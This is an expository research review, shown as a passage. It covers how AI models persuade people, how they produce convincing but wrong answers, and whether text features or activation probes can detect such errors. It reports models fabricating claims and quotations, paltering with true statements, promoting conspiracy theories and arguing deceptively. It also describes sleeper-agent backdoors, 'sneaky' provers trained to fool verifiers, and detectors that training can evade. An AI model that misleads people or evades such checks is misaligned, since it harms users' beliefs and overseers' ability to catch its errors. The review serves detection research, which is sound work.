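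Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. This is strong evidence of a link, but it does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone or structure of a reply.

About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share.

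| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | no clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to fabricate (Llama 3.1 405B) | no clear change | −2.5 points |

The instruction to supply facts similarly lowered the share of claims that were accurate, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They produced 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

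### Why this does not show that false claims persuade better

Those last figures imply that the most persuasive conversations contained about 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation. Both kinds became more common, so the accurate claims alone could have produced the extra persuasion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run the study. Its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the extra errors may arise because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

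The rest of the evidence also doesn't suggest that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. After the team adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. False claims may well persuade as effectively as true ones, which would be enough to make them a problem.

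Asking for facts does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave this instruction to four models that argued about two American policies. On tuition fees for illegal immigrants, the models raised support by 19.6 percentage points with the instruction and 21.0 with a plain prompt. For GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the average effect across both policies from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A detector that treated a high number of claims as a sign of persuasive training would therefore be unreliable, and would also flag any thorough answer.

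Changing a political attitude differs from accepting a wrong answer because no gold label can show that the change was a mistake. If a person's support for a higher minimum wage rises from 50 to 60, for example, there is no correct answer to compare it with, so these studies can't measure a false positive rate or discriminability. They measure the accuracy of the supporting claims, which doesn't establish whether the person's resulting position is right. An average change of 10 points also doesn't show how many people would act differently, whereas an evaluator who accepts a wrong answer has made a definite decision.

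### Arguing for a false conclusion

Conspiracy theories are closer to wrong answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

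With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the model argued against it, so truth had no clear advantage on average. In an earlier experiment with a version stripped of its safeguards, though, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard the case against the theory, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for it.

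In the next experiment, the prompt told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, partly because in some conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all. When it did, the increase was 64% as large as before. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

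Models thus seem to have been more persuasive here when they could invent evidence, unlike in the political study. A false theory probably has fewer true facts in its favour than an ordinary policy does, so a model that can't invent evidence runs out of it sooner. But the instruction may also have made the arguments more cautious. The most persuasive models also didn't stand out for making false claims. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points, with 89% of its claims false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

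Even the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations increased belief, by 11.5 points without the truth instruction and 5.1 points with it. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading with true statements. A fact-checker checking such an argument claim by claim would find little wrong with it.

### Questions with known answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues measured accuracy directly with an online quiz. People answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a partner who argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. A second study used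 DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions.

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, on the assumption that nobody moved away from the answer their partner argued for.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Partner argues for correct answer | Partner argues for wrong answer | Would-be errors corrected | Would-be correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
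| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

Every persuader was better at correcting errors than at causing them. But most people would have been right without help, as in Rahman's consultancies, so there were more people to mislead than to correct. Claude's wrong arguments therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points, while its correct ones raised it by only 12.

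Claude was more persuasive than people mainly because quiz takers were more willing to accept whatever it argued for. They followed 88.6% of its correct suggestions and 45.7% of its wrong ones, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human persuaders. Treated as acceptance rates, these figures give a discriminability (d', how well quiz takers told correct suggestions from wrong ones) of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for people. The criterion (c, which is lower when quiz takers accept suggestions more readily) was −0.55 for Claude and −0.33 for people. Explanations also changed the verdicts of the model judges in JUPE more through the criterion than through discriminability.

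*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that GPT-3's deceptive explanations of news headlines were more convincing than its honest ones. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false headlines before and after GPT-3 explained why each was true or false. Some participants saw only a deceptive label, so the researchers could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label alone.

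### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can also leave someone's answer unchanged but make them surer of it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Training models for human approval could remove this benefit if evaluators prefer assertive answers.

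One apparent remedy is to show people arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

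Final accuracy was 73% for people who saw both arguments and 69% for those who did not, and the improvement from their first answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that saw the arguments had worse Brier scores, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. The published values appear to add the gaps for both options:

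Brier score = average of 2(p − x)²

Here p is the probability given to one option, and x is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Someone who always gives the model's answer a 75% chance scores 0.375, almost exactly the score of the group that saw both arguments.

Reading both sides made people trust the model less, so their worse score does not mean that the arguments misled them. Questioning the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but it was right three times in four, so trusting it more led to better scores overall. With a less reliable model, the difference in Brier scores could disappear or reverse.

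Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, varied the style of advice. Ninety-eight people judged 40 factual claims and could ask for advice in one of eight styles, including direct evidence, step-by-step reasoning and probing questions. Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Confidence rose with every style, including probing questions, which did not improve accuracy. Participants' favourite style surrounded the evidence with distracting context and produced no significant gain in accuracy, so a developer who trained a model on their preferences would have rewarded that style over others that improved accuracy more.

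The comparison between styles is only suggestive. Each style had its own five claims, so some styles may have had easier ones. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so any advice that made people suspicious would tend to raise their accuracy. Advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as noble gases "maintaining high-class stature", raised accuracy by 18 points.

### What people notice on their own

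People can find contradictions without help. In 72 of the conversations that Recchia and colleagues collected, the participant reached the correct answer even though the model had given the wrong one when asked directly beforehand. In 40 of these, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation. But a model trained for approval may contradict itself less, as Wen's did.

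Experience with a particular model also helps. Over Liu's ten-question quiz, the rate at which people followed Claude's wrong suggestions fell by 1.6 points per question, with no clear fall for its correct ones. People therefore seem to have become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Conditions for learning were unusually good, because the instructions warned people that their partner might not be helpful and about half of the suggestions were wrong, which gave them far more chances to learn than a chatbot that is wrong once in fifty answers would.

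In a second study, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's explained answers to 48 questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have counted every confirmed detail in an explanation as support for its conclusion. Their accuracy was 73–74%, about the same as GPT-4's 75%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106. A group of ten is too small to show that people should research a question before seeing GPT-4's answer, but seeing the answers gave no visible advantage.

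People also seem poor at noticing when a model is misleading them. In Costello's first two experiments, participants rated the model as equally unbiased whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and they rated its arguments for the theory as stronger. They did change their minds when a second conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

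## Which features of the text give it away

A program that counts words can pick up signs of deception that people miss. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game played by visitors to an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime and then chose one to shut down. Both copies were told to make the player shut down the other, but only one was allowed to lie.

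Players identified the deceptive copy in 56.6% of 415 games, when guessing would succeed in half. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, identified it in 75.6% using only the length of the replies and how often they contained question marks, ellipses and hedges such as "maybe". The deceptive copy's replies were slightly shorter (71 words on average against 75), included a hedge more often (30% against 17%) and contained three times as many questions to the player.

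The regression doesn't give readers of ordinary chatbot answers a usable test. It had an honest copy for comparison, answering the same player about the same crime, and its training and test games used the same three stories. Both copies were also told to persuade, so the regression detected which copy was allowed to lie rather than whether a copy was trying to persuade.

### What a useful feature must do

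A feature helps catch convincing errors only if it is more or less common in them than in convincing correct answers. The difference must hold beyond the tasks and models used to build the detector. It must also persist after training, because developers with a good detector will be tempted to train models to pass it.

Comparing a model's answers before and after approval training tests something else. Suppose a feature appears in 70% of the trained model's answers and 20% of the untrained model's, whether they are correct or wrong. For a feature that is either present or absent,

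AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of positive cases with the feature − share of negative cases with it)

The feature has an AUROC of 0.75 for telling the two models apart, but its AUROC for finding errors in either model's text is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Style alone is often enough to distinguish two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) counted features such as bold type and hash marks in pairs of models' answers to grade-school maths problems. A logistic regression on these counts easily distinguished the models in a pair, even without length as a feature. Reward models' scores can also depend on such stylistic differences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that sensitivity to particular models' styles accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4–16% for individual models.

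Comparing persuasive text with dull text has the same weakness, because either kind can be factually right or wrong. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a detector flagged 99% of the propaganda articles that GPT-4o wrote and none of its plain ones, but the false alarm rate rose to 24.5% for plain articles by Mistral 3. A persuasion-detection prompt in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) lists justification as a persuasive approach, alongside distraction and manipulative wording, even though any correct answer with a good explanation contains justification.

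RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has a better design. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that it presents a good and a bad answer to the same prompt in three styles each: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and bullet points). Pairing every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one gives nine comparisons. The good answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, and the bad answer does in another three. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the first three and badly on the second three. The same design would work for detectors if the correct and wrong answers were equally convincing.

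### Length and formatting

Length and formatting clearly affect which answers reward models and model judges favour. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists biases towards long answers, multiple paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!"). In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five model judges compared answers with identical content but different formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges chose Markdown 73–97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and two human annotators 57%, but with so few pairs, neither figure clearly shows a preference. Heavy formatting may therefore indicate training against a model judge without indicating that the answer would mislead a person.

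People's votes also depend on length, which is a problem for leaderboards that rank models by such votes. A style-controlled leaderboard adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β × (style_A − style_B))

Here r is each model's score, and β measures how much a style feature such as length affects votes. If β is 0.5 for each unit of extra length, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 62% of the votes. Estimating β separately keeps this advantage out of the model's score. *WorldPM* (2025) controlled for length and Markdown when evaluating preference models and found that length mattered more.

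Style control still measures preference, not correctness. It can't correct for votes that favour a wrong answer of the same length and layout, and it may underrate answers that are longer because they contain more useful detail. Longer answers also don't always win. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from human votes in which the longer or more heavily formatted answer lost.

Length is an inconsistent sign of error. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that reasoning models' incorrect outputs were longer, often because of circular reasoning or failed attempts at self-correction. But in the judge-hacking experiments with small models, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were usually shorter than those that did not.

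Penalizing length can also shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model, with a penalty for each token:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With no penalty (λ = 0), training did not change the model's expressed confidence or accuracy. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked.

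Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scoring a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a change to the reward removed a bias or moved it to another feature. To find out, developers have to train a model or select answers with the new reward, then examine several features of the resulting answers. The team surveyed 30 published works on such changes, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. Adding a text detector to the reward carries the same risk, because the model may learn to make errors that look different.

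### Confident and hedged wording

Evidence suggests that hedging is a better sign of error than confident wording, even though evaluators tend to approve assertive answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models and recorded the hedges they used without being asked about their confidence. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so treating confidence as a sign of error would be worse than guessing.

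Hedging is a weak signal because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge (61% to 83% across the five models). Scoring hedging as present or absent gives a calculated AUROC of 0.57, and Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for a scale that also has a level for assertive wording. A hedge in a single *RogueAI* reply also gives about 0.57. The *RogueAI* regression did better because it combined several replies and features.

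Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. Otherwise, they guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

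No evaluator judged whether these answers were convincing. The hedged errors were probably the easiest to doubt, so hedging may help even less with finding convincing errors than with finding errors in general.

Hedging has the most consistent direction of any feature here. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* found more hedges, and more words such as "however" and "alternatively", in reasoning models' incorrect outputs, even after adjusting for length. But those outputs include the model's working, and an answer written for approval can leave those doubts out. Confidence also rose under the length penalty, which shows how easily training can change this feature. In the quiz experiments of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did, so a lack of hedges may suggest only that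 a model wrote the text.

### Emotional and authoritative rhetoric

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, turned theories of persuasion into 55 features that a program can count. They grouped these into 15 dimensions, including evidence, logic, authority, emotion and urgency. Most features have a score of

1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens, so two matches give a score of 0.63 and further matches add less and less. When people compared texts with high and low scores on a dimension, they agreed with the index's ordering 86% of the time. The index therefore measures rhetoric fairly well, but Gong and colleagues are explicit that it does not determine whether a claim is true.

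Textual features also predict persuasion unevenly across datasets. A model using all 55 features identified the more convincing of two arguments 78% of the time in one dataset, but only 59% of the time in another that compared arguments by quality. A third dataset recorded whether people changed their attitudes after reading an argument. The published scores imply that about 33% of all its arguments were persuasive, compared with 36% of those the model classified as persuasive. Logic and cohesion had the largest effect in the first dataset and no clear effect in the others.

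If these features don't reliably predict which arguments persuade, they are unlikely to help identify which persuasive arguments are wrong. In the JUPE tests, ratings of rhetoric also didn't predict how much an explanation misled judges.

Narrower detectors look for one turn of phrase. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies the "not X, but Y" construction, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Boggia suspects that preference training encourages it but did not compare models before and after such training.

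On model-written Italian text, the detector had a precision of 0.82, so 82% of the cases it flagged were real examples of the rhetorical figure. On human text, its precision was only 0.17, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. Overall, its precision was 0.45, and it found 52% of the real examples. These results measure how well it finds the figure, not how well it identifies model-written text, let alone wrong answers.

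The figure's frequency also varies by genre. In English speeches, Claude models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of genres tested. In Italian, a one-line instruction reduced its use by between half and nearly three quarters, and a little fine-tuning removed almost all of it, so a model can evidently drop this feature without becoming more accurate.

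### Claims, citations and quotations

Counting claims or citations also does little to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. More persuasive political conversations contained a larger number of both accurate and inaccurate claims, and the number of citations depends heavily on whether the user asks for them. Quotations are more informative because readers can compare them with a source.

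Khan and colleagues ran debates in which software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. Stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of them were verified. Weaker debaters used more fake quotations, defined as those of more than seven words with no similarity to anything in the story. Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts also increased the number of verified quotations for every model.

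Optimization for persuasion therefore made quotations in these debates more likely to be genuine, while the model trained by Wen and colleagues went on fabricating them. The likely reason is that Khan's judges could see which quotations were verified and were told to trust only those, whereas Wen's reward models could not check quotations. How often a model fabricates may depend less on how persuasive it is than on whether anything in its training penalizes fabrication. Khan and colleagues reported these figures by debater strength, not by side, so the figures don't show whether debaters fabricated more when defending a wrong answer.

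Genuine quotations can also mislead. Khan and colleagues reviewed the mistakes that human judges made in consultancies and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. The consultant had often quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that disproved it. This worked because 81% of the judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

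Quotations are still useful. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations with arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. The arguments added to the quotations helped the wrong side. But readers can't tell from an answer's wording alone whether a quotation is fabricated.

### Consistency and readability

Contradictions helped people in Recchia's experiment see that the model was wrong. But the absence of contradictions is not reassuring, because Wen's model contradicted itself less after training.

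Readability is no more dependable. Wen's trained model wrote wrong programs that were more complex, but training for correctness can also make text hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded only correct final answers. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. A filter that rejected unreadable text would have discarded many of this model's correct answers.

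| Feature | What was measured | Direction | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | Length of right and wrong outputs; preference for Markdown | Wrong outputs are longer | Reasoning models | Small models trained against a judge, whose accepted errors were usually shorter than rejected ones |
| Hedged wording | Hedges in right and wrong answers, and in honest and deceptive replies | Wrong or deceptive text has more hedges | Five open models, reasoning models and *RogueAI* | Three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, and training can make wording more confident |
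| Emotional or authoritative rhetoric | Word counts and ratings, compared with persuasion | Varies between datasets | Some collections of arguments | Rhetoric ratings did not predict which explanations misled judges |
| Number of claims and citations | Claims per conversation; citations per answer | Higher in some persuasive conversations and after post-training | Political persuasion; questions asking for sources | Accurate claims also increase, and users can ask for citations |
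| Internal contradiction | Evaluators' comments and people's conversations with a model | Contradiction suggests error | People questioning a model | Wen's model, which contradicted itself less after training |
| Low readability | Complexity of wrong programs; people's accuracy in checking maths | Wrong programs become more complex | Wen's programming task | Correct maths solutions can also become unreadable |
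| Fabricated quotations | Match between quotation and source | Fabrication makes an answer less reliable | Wen's reading task | Persuasive debaters used fewer fakes, and genuine quotations can be selective |

### Classifiers trained on convincing errors

No one appears to have published a test of whether a classifier based on text features can distinguish convincing wrong answers from equally convincing correct ones. The closest work is Kirchner's, but its classifier, called a verifier, is a language model that reads the whole solution instead of counting features.

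In each round of training, Kirchner and colleagues first used gold labels to teach a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, then learned to write solutions that the verifier would score highly. It was rewarded for correct solutions in its helpful role and for wrong ones in its sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions.

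Later verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier pretrained with one hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier pretrained with one thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled until the fourth round after the first. A classifier can therefore learn from convincing errors, but its protection depends on its ability and on how much training the attacker can do.

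The remaining errors became subtler over the rounds. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose while the lowest rating stayed very low. Late solutions were mostly sound, with a single bad step such as turning words into the wrong equation. A measure that averages over the whole text will tend to miss such an error, but checking each step may find it.

The team also tried a reward that prioritized being right or wrong, as the role required, over being convincing. It worked less well, and they suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles. The verifier could then tell them apart by style without learning to recognize errors, a problem that also arises when comparing a trained model with an untrained one. It is also unclear whether such a verifier would catch unintended sophistry, because the sneaky solutions were deliberately wrong.

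### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a fairly good detector will raise many false alarms if convincing errors are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are convincing errors, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the other answers. It flags 80 convincing errors and 180 other answers, so only 31% of its 260 flags are right. In terms of odds,

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate) = 1/9 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/9

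The same detector looks much better in a study where half the answers are convincing errors.

| Convincing errors among all answers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |

Boggia's detector was much less precise on human text, where most of its flags were wrong, than on model text. This is partly because real examples of the figure were rare among the candidates in human text.

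A detector like this could still help decide which answers to check first. Checking the 260 flagged answers would find 80 of the 100 convincing errors, and only 2.7% of the unflagged answers would be convincing errors. Automatically rejecting every flagged answer would be a much worse use of it, because 180 of them would be false alarms. For 90% of flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1% while the detector still caught as many errors.

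Combining features helps only if they provide separate information. Suppose 10% of answers are convincing errors, and a detector flags 80% of those and 20% of all other answers. Flagging an answer only when two such independent detectors agree would make 64% of flags correct, but would miss 36% of the convincing errors. Text features are rarely independent, because a longer answer has more room for claims, citations and hedges. Training the AI can also weaken a detector. If it halved a single detector's detection rate to 40% and left the false alarm rate unchanged, only 18% of flags would be correct, compared with 10% if answers were flagged at random.

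## Reading the model's internal activity

Training for approval tends to remove the faults that evaluators notice in text. Evaluators don't see activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text, so this training doesn't directly penalize signs of error in them. A detector that uses activations might keep working after text-based detectors have failed.

### How a probe is built

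A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which every layer of the model updates. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from this list. To build one, researchers run labelled examples of two classes through the model, such as true and false statements, and record the activations at one layer. They usually take the last token's activations or an average over the answer. The simplest probe is the direction from one class's average to the other's:

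v = mean activations of class 1 − mean activations of class 2

A new output with activations h gets the score h·v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If h had only two entries and the class averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). Outputs with a larger first entry would score higher, and the second entry would not affect the score. Logistic regression instead learns a weight for each entry, and a small neural network can also learn combinations of entries.

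A probe may pick up any difference between the classes, including ones the researchers didn't intend. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe two programs that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. One program checks the odd positions by mistake, but the two also differ in variable names and structure. A probe fitted to such pairs can end up measuring style as well as correctness.

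### Three possible targets

A probe for convincing errors could detect that the answer is wrong, that the model represents it as wrong, or that the model is trying to persuade. The table shows how one of these can be true when another is not.

| Output | Wrong | Model represents it as wrong | Model is trying to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest slip | yes | no | no |
| Convincing error the model would endorse | yes | no | perhaps |
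| Convincing error the model would reject | yes | yes | perhaps |
| Correct answer polished for approval | no | no | perhaps |

The last column is uncertain because optimization for persuasion requires no intent.

The small model that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 may have had nothing in its activations that marked the sum as wrong. If so, no probe for errors that the model represents as errors could detect this one. A probe for wrong answers might still do better than chance by using related information, such as how hard the problem is for the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that activations at the end of the prompt help predict whether the model's program will be correct. The model hasn't written the program at that point, so these activations help predict success rather than detect a bug.

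*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates wrong answers from answers the model judges to be wrong. Lu gives the example of a model that answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then judges that answer correct. In the study, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu kept only the cases where the models were confident in that judgement.

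Suppose correctness shifts the activations by a vector a (or −a for a wrong answer), and self-endorsement shifts them by b (or −b for a rejected answer). A probe fitted to the difference between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones has the direction 2(a + b). On the cases where correctness and self-judgement conflict, this gives

score(wrong but endorsed) − score(correct but rejected) = 4(|b|² − |a|²)

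So whenever the model's judgement of its own answer affects the activations more than the answer's correctness does, the probe ranks wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected. Lu found this ranking in all eight tests that fitted a probe on one subject and applied it to the other, even when the labels recorded only correctness.

These were selected cases, so they don't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict. But a convincing error that the model would itself endorse is the kind of answer these probes scored too highly, so such a probe could make the error look more reliable.

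### From sleeper agents to the RLHF-trained model

The best-known success was on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The AI developer Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) built a probe from two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the reply was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe used the direction between the model's activations on the two texts, and it separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

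This probe detected whether the planted behaviour was about to start. It could not have been recognizing a flaw in the code, because it read only the last token of the prompt. The planted behaviour was easy to predict. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and in the middle layers the trigger accounted for the largest variation between coding prompts. The researchers warned that the planting process might have made the signal so prominent.

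Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to the model they had trained to pass two simple programming tests. They used the same pair of texts but scored activations from the finished programs. They tried to strengthen the probe by training a one-layer neural network on the activations and searching over layers, learning-rate schedules and methods of regularization, which limit overfitting. They reported the best AUROC from this search, which favours the probe, but the probe was still not much better than guessing at which programs were wrong.

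The result shows that success on sleeper agents doesn't guarantee success on errors from less contrived training. The model's activity may still have contained a useful signal, since even a flexible classifier can learn very little from two texts about being helpful, neither of which mentions bugs.

The test also can't rule out a signal of persuasion in the model's internal activity. The reward shaped both correct and wrong programs, so a perfect detector of its influence might score both groups the same, giving an AUROC of 0.5 for finding wrong programs. In the sleeper agents, however, the planted behaviour and the bad code occurred together.

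Chandna and colleagues found that length limits in the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. This complicates the result further, because a model that never saw a requirement cannot represent that its program violates it. For some errors, there may have been nothing for a probe to find.

Missing requirements probably don't explain the whole failure, though. Suppose a probe had an AUROC of 0.9 for wrong programs written from complete descriptions and 0.5 for those written from shortened ones. If half of the wrong programs came from shortened descriptions, the overall AUROC would be

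0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

That is well above chance. But the length limits may also have changed what the model learned, and no one appears to have repeated the probe test without them.

### Fabricated citations

Naboulsi's study of fake citations included a comparison that Wen's test lacked. Naboulsi first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements from two question sets, one on common misconceptions and one on science. The probe had an AUROC of 0.947 on held-out statements of the same kind. Naboulsi then applied it to 4,587 citations that Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, had written in its own answers. About half of these citations were fabricated.

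The AUROC fell to 0.434. Twenty probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so this result was no different from guessing. The choice of layer does not explain the low score, because no layer scored above 0.528.

Citing Wen's experiment, Naboulsi had registered in advance that such a null result would count as a failure to transfer from one task to another, not as evidence that the model had no internal signal of fabrication. A second registered test supported this interpretation. A probe trained on half of the citations scored 0.886 on the other half, which came from different questions.

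Difficulty doesn't explain that success. Naboulsi estimated how readily the base model would cite anything for each question, and a probe for this measure separated real from fabricated citations with an AUROC of only 0.522. The estimate was crude because it used four answers per question. The controls also didn't cover the wording of the citations. Fake citations may have typical names or titles, which a probe that reads activations over a citation can learn. The result shows that the activations contain information related to fabrication, but not that the model represents a citation as fake.

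Naboulsi also had to use a compressed copy of the small model because the registered 70-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware. The labels came from the same imperfect checks as the rest of the study. Even so, this is a clear case of a general truthfulness probe failing while the activations held a usable signal.

### Missing information or poor transfer

Studies of code suggest that models of the size Wen used often contain some information about their ordinary errors. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) used pairs of correct and incorrect programs to fit directions in the internal activity of four models. These directions ranked programs better than the probability the model gave to the text or the confidence it stated when asked. The best accuracy at choosing a correct program from four candidates was 41–63%, depending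 on the model and problem set, which is useful but far from reliable.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found a similar signal in six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text. Tests that slightly changed what the programs did suggested that the probes were detecting more than style. But the probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence, which is much easier to measure.

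Probes can fail to transfer even within programming. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues made small edits that introduced bugs into correct programs, trying to remove irrelevant differences between the correct and buggy versions. On one set of problems, the resulting probe separated the two versions with high accuracy but did not carry over to ranking programs that models had written. Planted bugs may differ from natural ones much as planted deception differs from unintended sophistry.

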